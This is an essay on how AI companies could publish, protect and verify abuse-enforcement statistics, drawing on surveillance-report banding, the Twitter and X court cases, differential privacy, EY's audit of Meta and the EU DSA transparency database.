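Banding means publishing a range, such as 0 to 499, instead of an exact count. The best-known example is how companies report the American government's national security requests for customer data. The FBI can send a company a national security letter demanding customer records, but not the content of messages. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, most of them approved by a secret court, can demand content as well. Until 2014 the government treated even the total number of these requests as classified. It relaxed that policy after Edward Snowden's leaks, and the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 now lets companies choose among four kinds of report.

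| Width of bands | Frequency | What the company may count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Every six months | Letters, orders for content and other orders separately, with some further detail on the other orders |
| 500 | Every six months | Letters, orders for content and other orders separately |
| 250 | Every six months | All requests together |
| 100 | Every year | All requests together |

A company can thus report in narrow bands or in separate categories, but not both. Every set of bands starts at zero. If a company using bands of 500 received one order for content, three other orders and no letters, it would report "0–499" for each and could not say that it received no letters. In reports that list letters and orders separately, the act also requires figures on surveillance orders to be at least 180 days old, and a company must wait 540 days before it includes the first order for a new product.

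Bands make trends hard to read. A change from "0–499" to "500–999" could mean that requests rose from 499 to 500 or from none to 999.

### Twitter's lawsuit over exact numbers

Twitter wanted to publish more precise figures than the bands allowed. In April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report on the requests it had received in the second half of 2013. The draft contained exact numbers, narrower ranges such as 1–24, and a zero wherever that was the true figure. The FBI replied that the details were classified, but that Twitter could say the requests affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users. Twitter sued that October, arguing that the restriction violated its freedom of speech.

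The case lasted more than eight years. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided it in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023). The judges applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for restrictions on speech, and still ruled for the government. They accepted that hostile states and terrorists would learn from exact figures how heavily the government was watching Twitter, what kind of data it was collecting and whether the service was a safe place to communicate. They also reasoned that if Twitter could publish such figures, other companies would too, and adversaries could compare them. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

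The judges relied mainly on classified evidence that Twitter never saw. One of its lawyers had passed the background check for a security clearance, but the government refused to show him the evidence, saying he had no need to know it. The digital-rights group EFF called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference" to government secrecy. However, the trial judge had found the government's first explanation inadequate and ruled in its favour only after officials submitted much more detailed evidence.

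The ruling covers AI companies that receive the same kinds of request, but it doesn't give them a reason to hide their own abuse figures. The law that restricts reports on secret government orders doesn't stop a company from publishing how many fraudsters it banned. Some of the reasoning still applies, because a fraudster can infer from a zero or a sudden rise where a company is looking, just as a spy can infer where the FBI is looking.

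### Telling different people different amounts

Tiered disclosure gives the public, auditors and authorities different levels of detail about the same facts. A recent example concerns security flaws rather than abuse. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat and that the newer "post-quantum" standards don't share them. The companies had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

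Readers don't have to rely entirely on the companies, because The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency has its own experts and no obvious reason to favor two American AI companies, so its confirmation is good evidence, even though its information came through the US government.

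The public part of the disclosure gave organisations enough to act on, because they could move to the new standards without knowing exactly what was wrong with the old ones. But it also caused confusion. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The two notices may have been compatible, but outsiders lacked the details to tell.

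An AI company could publish abuse figures as rounded totals and ranges, show an auditor every exact number, and give the authorities the details of serious threats. As a safeguard, a company that withholds a figure could be required to publish what the figure measures and why it is secret. American surveillance law similarly requires the government to publish a summary of how the secret surveillance court interpreted the law when it withholds one of the court's important opinions.

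### Which methods have been accepted

Each of these methods has a record of use somewhere, but mostly for other kinds of data.

| Method | Who has accepted it, and for what | Problem for AI abuse figures |
|---|---|---|
| Small-cell suppression | Statistical agencies, for tables about people; Congress, for some surveillance estimates | Subtraction can undo it |
| Differential privacy | The US Census Bureau, for the 2020 census; technology companies, for some usage data | No agreed value of ε, or agreement on whether to protect an account, a person or a conversation |
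| Grouped summaries of conversations | Anthropic, for research on how people use Claude | Misses rare abuse; no formal guarantee unless combined with differential privacy |
| Banding and delay | Congress and a federal appeals court, for national security requests | Hides changes that the public needs to see |
| Tiered disclosure | Governments, for classified material; security researchers, for unfixed flaws | No agreement on who should receive the full figures |

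There appears to be no standard for publishing AI abuse data safely. The templates under the EU's Digital Services Act don't specify how much noise to add to the figures or when an exact figure would help an attacker.

The European board's draft, the closest thing to a general rule on privacy, sets three tests for anonymous data. The data must not contain a combination of details unique to one person, be linkable to information about that person held elsewhere, or allow a specific, meaningful conclusion about them. The board notes that people can draw such conclusions from totals as well as from individual records. One of its suggested checks is whether the conclusion would still be possible without the person's records, which is close to the idea behind differential privacy.

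Anthropic already assesses its research data against the three tests. The tests may still change, as the board was taking comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). They check only whether data exposes people, so a company could pass all of them and still publish instructions for evading its classifiers.

### Turning internal figures into a public table

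The example below shows an invented company combining several of the methods. It banned 12,850 accounts between January and June, each under one rule. The company adds noise with an ε of 0.5 to the larger counts and gives its auditor everything in the left-hand column.

| Internal figure | Published figure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud bans: 12,000 | 12,003 | Noise protects individuals and barely changes the count |
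| Hacking bans: 846 | 845 | Same |
| Weapons bans: 4 | 0–49 | An exact figure could expose people and show how little the company catches |
| All bans: 12,850 | No separate total | Subtracting the other figures would leave 2, showing that the weapons count is close to zero |
| Hacking bans in Iceland: 1; in Europe: 212 | Europe: 214 | Someone might identify the person in Iceland |
| Hacking bans from a detector for one particular disguise: 310 | Nothing until the company replaces the detector | Attackers would learn to avoid that disguise |
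| Share of hacking requests caught: 91% overall, 41% in one language | 91% overall | Attackers would switch to the weaker language |
| Time to detect hacking: median 6 days, slowest tenth over 74 days | The same | Identifies nobody and doesn't show how to avoid detection |
| Mistaken bans in a random sample: 8% | 8%, with a margin of error | Same |

No account appears under two rules, so a single ε of 0.5 covers both the fraud and hacking counts. The regional table counts the hacking accounts again and uses another 0.5, which brings the total ε for those accounts to 1.

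The published table still lets readers compare fraud with hacking and judge how quickly the company acts. But it leaves out most of the information about weapons, which readers might want most. An estimate of prevalence wouldn't help much, because abuse this rare would hardly appear in a sample. The auditor could compensate by reporting whether the company handled the four cases properly, without describing them.

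### Can "security" hide embarrassment?

The last two rows would be the hardest for the company to publish, because it would have to admit that one ban in twelve was a mistake and that a tenth of hackers went unnoticed for more than ten weeks. Security is a weak reason to withhold a figure when attackers could learn much the same by trying. The company could argue that publishing the 74-day figure would show attackers how long they can expect to operate, but attackers can measure that with their own accounts, while the public has no other way to find out.

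The cryptography statement shows how hard it can be to separate the two motives. The companies say they "promptly" reported the weaknesses but are withholding the dates that would let the public check. Exact dates might help a rival or a hostile state work out which models made the discoveries. They might also show that the companies took several weeks to report them. US officials know when they received the reports but would have to rely on the companies for the discovery dates.

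The FBI had to persuade a court that publishing Twitter's figures would be dangerous, and its first attempt failed, but an AI company can leave a number out of a voluntary report without persuading anyone. It can also change its approach from one report to the next, publishing detection times when they are short and citing security to withhold them when they are long.

A company can make it harder to leave out figures that look bad by fixing the format of its report before the reporting period begins, when it doesn't yet know which ones will. Anthropic has accepted a similar principle for its research data. Under its privacy rules, unflattering findings about how people use Claude don't count as a privacy harm, and its agreements with outside researchers leave them free to publish such findings.

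Companies should also publish withheld abuse figures after a fixed period. American classification rules set a default limit of ten years, which officials can extend to 25, and no information may stay classified indefinitely. Detection methods go out of date much faster than most state secrets, so two years would be a reasonable default for abuse figures, with extensions only for figures that would reveal weaknesses the company still can't fix.

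Some figures will still deserve protection for reasons that outsiders can't see. The judges in Twitter's case found the secret evidence convincing, and an auditor who read a company's files might likewise be convinced that a count of weapons bans needs protection. But the company shouldn't decide this alone. To replace "over 74 days" with a vaguer figure, it should first have to convince the auditor that the exact number would help an attacker.

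## How can outsiders tell whether published abuse figures are true?

Abuse figures need checking because a company can make a mistake, choose a flattering method or invent a number. This applies both to published figures and to those an auditor agrees should stay secret, such as a count of weapons bans. Outsiders can re-label a sample of conversations, plant test cases, compare a figure with records held elsewhere, or compare companies that use the same definitions.

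### Re-labelling a random sample

An auditor can check an estimate of how common abuse is by drawing a random sample of conversations, having independent reviewers decide which ones break the rules, and recomputing the rate. Abuse is rare, so it helps to sample flagged and unflagged conversations separately.

Suppose a company's classifier flagged 2,000 of a million conversations. The reviewers read 500 of the flagged conversations and find that 250 are abusive, which suggests that about 1,000 of the 2,000 are. They also read 10,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations and find one that is abusive, which suggests that the classifier missed about 100. The estimated total is 1,100 abusive conversations, or 0.11% of the million. The estimated detection rate, the share of abuse that the company caught, is 1,000/1,100, or 91%.

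That 91% depends heavily on a single conversation. The reviewers could plausibly have found one abusive conversation by chance whether the classifier had missed three or 550, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. If they read 100,000 unflagged conversations and found ten abusive ones, the range would narrow to roughly 85% to 95%. But that would take ten times as much work and show strangers ten times as many private conversations.

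Even a large sample of conversations can produce a wrong figure. Reviewers who follow the company's labelling guide will repeat its mistakes, so if the guide classes requests for fake product reviews as ordinary marketing, they will too. They may also miss an attacker who splits a job across several accounts. And they can't sample conversations the company never stored, which may include those of business customers who pay for extra privacy.

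### EY's examination of Meta's figures

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has had the accounting firm EY check its enforcement figures. Meta promised an outside assessment in August 2020 and published the results in May 2022, covering the last three months of 2021. Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* reports that Meta gave EY the data it asked for and access to dozens of employees, and that EY inspected records and recalculated figures.

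Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes EY's opinion that Meta had calculated its figures fairly, in all material respects, under Meta's own criteria, and that its controls over the process were suitably designed. The figures included prevalence, pieces of content acted on, appeals and restored content.

EY gave no opinion on Meta's rules or on its "identifying, labeling, or actioning of violating content". This is a large exclusion, because Meta's prevalence estimates depend on its reviewers' labels. At least two people label each sampled item, and a third settles disagreements. If those reviewers had all mistaken a common kind of threat for jokes, the prevalence figure would have been too low, but EY could still have found that Meta calculated it correctly.

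The examination was still useful because it made invented totals and arithmetic errors less likely. It also covered Facebook's figures for content restored after being treated as spam. Facebook restored 54.1 million such pieces, although users had appealed against only 21,600 of its spam decisions. Counting only appeals would therefore miss nearly all of these mistakes.

EY's examination may have been a one-off. Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023), a timeline published a year later, lists no second assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of Facebook and Instagram, which cover their duty to publish reports in Europe, but these audits do not repeat EY's worldwide examination.

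### Planting known test cases

Researchers can measure detection without relying on the company's labels by breaking its rules on purpose. They might open 200 ordinary-looking accounts, use each to ask for help with a scripted fraud, and count how many the company bans. If it bans 150, its detection rate for that kind of fraud is 75%, with a plausible range of about 68% to 81%.

Readers can use this rate to estimate the total number of fraudsters from the company's published count. If the company banned 3,000 real accounts for the same kind of fraud, the estimate is 3,000/0.75, or 4,000. That assumes real fraudsters are as easy to catch as the researchers. If they are more experienced and get caught only half the time, the true number is 6,000.

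The company might also recognise the test accounts and ban them more readily than real ones. Outsiders can see bans but not silent flags, so they may count a case as missed while the company's staff are investigating it. The company would have to open its logs afterwards to settle the matter.

Some tests are impossible or dangerous. Researchers can't lawfully make child-abuse images to see whether a company notices them, and a realistic request for help with a biological weapon might produce instructions that work. For other kinds of abuse, an auditor could agree on the test with a few senior managers and not tell the staff who run detection when it will happen. The company should then leave the test accounts out of the number of bans it publishes.

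### Comparing figures with other people's records

Outsiders can check some figures against records held outside the company. NCMEC knows how many child-abuse reports each company sent, and governments could count their own requests for user data. Comparing these totals takes little work and doesn't require anyone to read private conversations. But NCMEC's records can't reveal abuse that a company never found, and no outside body has a record of most account bans, including those AI companies impose for fraud.

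In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires social media and other online platforms to send a public database a statement of reasons for each decision to restrict content or an account, and to publish periodic totals. Since 1 July 2025, the European Commission has required companies to use standard, machine-readable templates for those totals, and the first reports in the new format came out in February 2026. CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data* points out that outsiders can check the totals against the database because both use the same categories.

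*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) made that comparison for eight large platforms, using 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025. The table shows actions that seven of the platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their rules, and its two columns should match.

| Platform | Company's report | EU database |
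|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

Differences in classification may explain some of the gaps. Snapchat attributes only 2,961 actions in its report to outside complaints about illegal content, while the database has 1.76 million such actions, so Snapchat may have classified the same decisions differently in each. But Snapchat sent the database only 2.45 million entries in total, far short of the 19.8 million in its report.

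If a company's two figures differ, at least one is wrong or measures something else, but the mismatch doesn't show which. A match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company supplied both figures. X's reports were among the best of the eight for quality, but its database entries received the lowest possible score. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the reports and the entries.

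### Common definitions and AI chatbots

The EU templates are also meant to make companies' figures comparable, which requires every company to count in the same way. Even two services with the same owner may count differently. In 2021, Meta counted a removed Facebook post with four photographs as five pieces of content, one for the post and one for each photograph, but counted an identical post removed from Instagram as one. EY could accept both methods because both followed Meta's criteria.

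The first standardised reports show that platforms can fill in the same template differently. They were supposed to give the accuracy of automated moderation for each official EU language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave them by neither language nor country. User counts can also be wrong. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people.

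Anthropic and OpenAI both use the templates, so they already cover AI chatbots to some extent. The database is less likely to help, because the platforms that must send it every decision are those that spread users' content to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot isn't public. Only the very largest platforms and search engines must break down accuracy by language. Outsiders can therefore compare two AI companies' totals but probably can't check either total against individual decisions.

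Even when companies use common definitions, their figures may agree closely and all be too low if every company overlooks the same kind of abuse.

### What California demanded from X

An American state that wanted to copy the EU's approach would have to deal with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. The leading case on abuse figures concerns AB 587, a 2022 California law that applied to social media companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue.

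Twice a year, each company had to tell the state's attorney general whether its rules defined hate speech or racism, extremism, misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and, after an amendment, drug distribution. It had to supply any such definitions and report how many items in each category it had flagged, acted on and removed, how often people had viewed and shared them, and how many users had appealed and won. Omitting or misrepresenting this information could cost a company up to $15,000 per violation per day. Many of these numbers resemble the ones an AI company's abuse report would need.

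X sued, but a trial judge refused to block the law, treating the reports as factual information about a commercial product, which states can require fairly easily. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). The judges held that the reports would make a company reveal its opinions on contentious subjects, such as what counts as hate speech. Because that was not commercial speech, the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the test the same court had applied in Twitter's case. They concluded that the law probably failed this test because California had demanded more than it needed to inform consumers.

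The ruling against the definitions also covered the statistics, because the law required companies to sort them into the same categories. California didn't argue that the law could survive strict scrutiny, so the decision doesn't show how a better-defended law would have fared. Tech Policy Press reports that the state settled in February 2025, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that a final judgment the next month permanently blocked these parts of the law.

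### Which figures a state may still require

The Ninth Circuit did not rule out all disclosure laws. It distinguished California's law from one in Texas that required "high-level statistics" without mentioning controversial topics. It also suggested that a state might require a sample of removed posts without an explanation for each removal. But it expressly declined to decide whether such a law would be constitutional.

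Courts can block even a requirement to publish a simple count. In its *Order Granting in Part & Den. in Part Mot. for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked a duty to publish how many children use a platform. The judge saw no reason why publishing the number would protect any child, and noted that it described how users behave and revealed little about how companies run their services. On that reasoning, a state might find it easier to require an AI company to publish its detection rate, which measures the quality of the company's work, than an estimate of how many of its users are criminals.

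A federal judge in New York was more favourable to compulsory reports. In August 2026 he dismissed X's challenge to a law covering similar subjects to California's (Stempel, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X*). He reasoned that a calorie count is still a fact, even though a restaurant uses judgement when it chooses to sell fattening food. His decision doesn't bind courts in California, where many AI companies are based.

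The first major test for AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data used to train their models, and xAI sued to stop it. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law for now. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare products. But he applied a stricter test than courts have traditionally used for factual disclosures and warned that xAI might eventually win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

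Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts that relate to the product, rather than judgements, and to avoid imposing the government's view of a disputed issue. An AI law that followed this advice could require companies to report how many accounts they closed under each of their own rules, along with appeals, reversals, response times and error rates. Requiring a count of "extremist" conversations or a rating of how harmful each case was would be riskier.

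This advice conflicts with the need for common definitions. The totals won't be comparable if every company counts violations of its own rules, but a state that writes the categories itself may lose in court. A state could start with fraud, hacking and child-abuse material, where the conflict should be smaller because criminal law already defines them and few people dispute that they are wrong.

### When looking harder makes a company look worse

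A company can also make its published figures look better by doing less, even if they are accurate. American law, for example, requires companies to report child-abuse material they find but doesn't generally require them to search for it. A company that stops searching will have less to report, and a careless reader may think its service has become safer.

Two invented companies show how misleading bans can be on their own.

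| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1 million | 1 million |
| Share of conversations scanned | 100% | 30% |
| Human reviewers | 200 | 40 |
| Accounts banned | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Planted test cases caught | 160 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Estimated abusive accounts | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last row divides each company's bans by its detection rate. Both companies have the same amount of abuse, but A appears to have four times as much because it catches more of it. If a regulator told both to keep bans below 5,000, B would already comply, and A's cheapest way to comply would be to lay off reviewers.

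Percentages can also fail to show how much abuse a company missed. Meta publishes a "proactive rate", the share of the content it acted on that it had found before any user reported it. For hate speech on Facebook, this was 95.9% in late 2021. The rate leaves out hate speech that nobody caught, so it would be the same whether Facebook had missed a thousand posts or a billion. It would even rise if users reported fewer posts. For a chatbot, the rate would mean almost nothing, because the abuser is often the only person who sees the conversation and could report it.

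Detection rates are better, but only if someone independent checks them. In the EU reports, YouTube stated that its automated systems had a recall, or detection rate, of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. X reported 98.65%. YouTube may have been very bad at finding violating videos, or it may have measured itself against a much harder standard. A company that tests its software mainly on violations it has already found will get an excellent score. A regulator that published a ranking of companies by these rates without auditing them would reward the company with the easiest test.

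A cheaper remedy would be for companies to publish how much they search for abuse alongside what they find. Each company would report the share of conversations it scans, the languages it covers, the number of randomly chosen conversations its staff read and the number of reviewers it employs. Accountants could check much of this against payrolls and computing bills. Readers could then see whether bans had fallen because the company was searching less. But effort is an imperfect measure, since 200 reviewers may spend their time on spam, and a poor classifier can scan every conversation and find little.

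Companies should therefore publish how much effort they put into finding abuse every six months, and have an auditor measure detection rates at least once a year using re-labelled samples and planted cases. The auditor should measure mistaken bans at the same time, because a company could achieve a perfect detection rate by banning everyone. A regulator that wants a target could set a minimum detection rate and a maximum share of mistaken bans for each serious kind of abuse, but no target for total bans.
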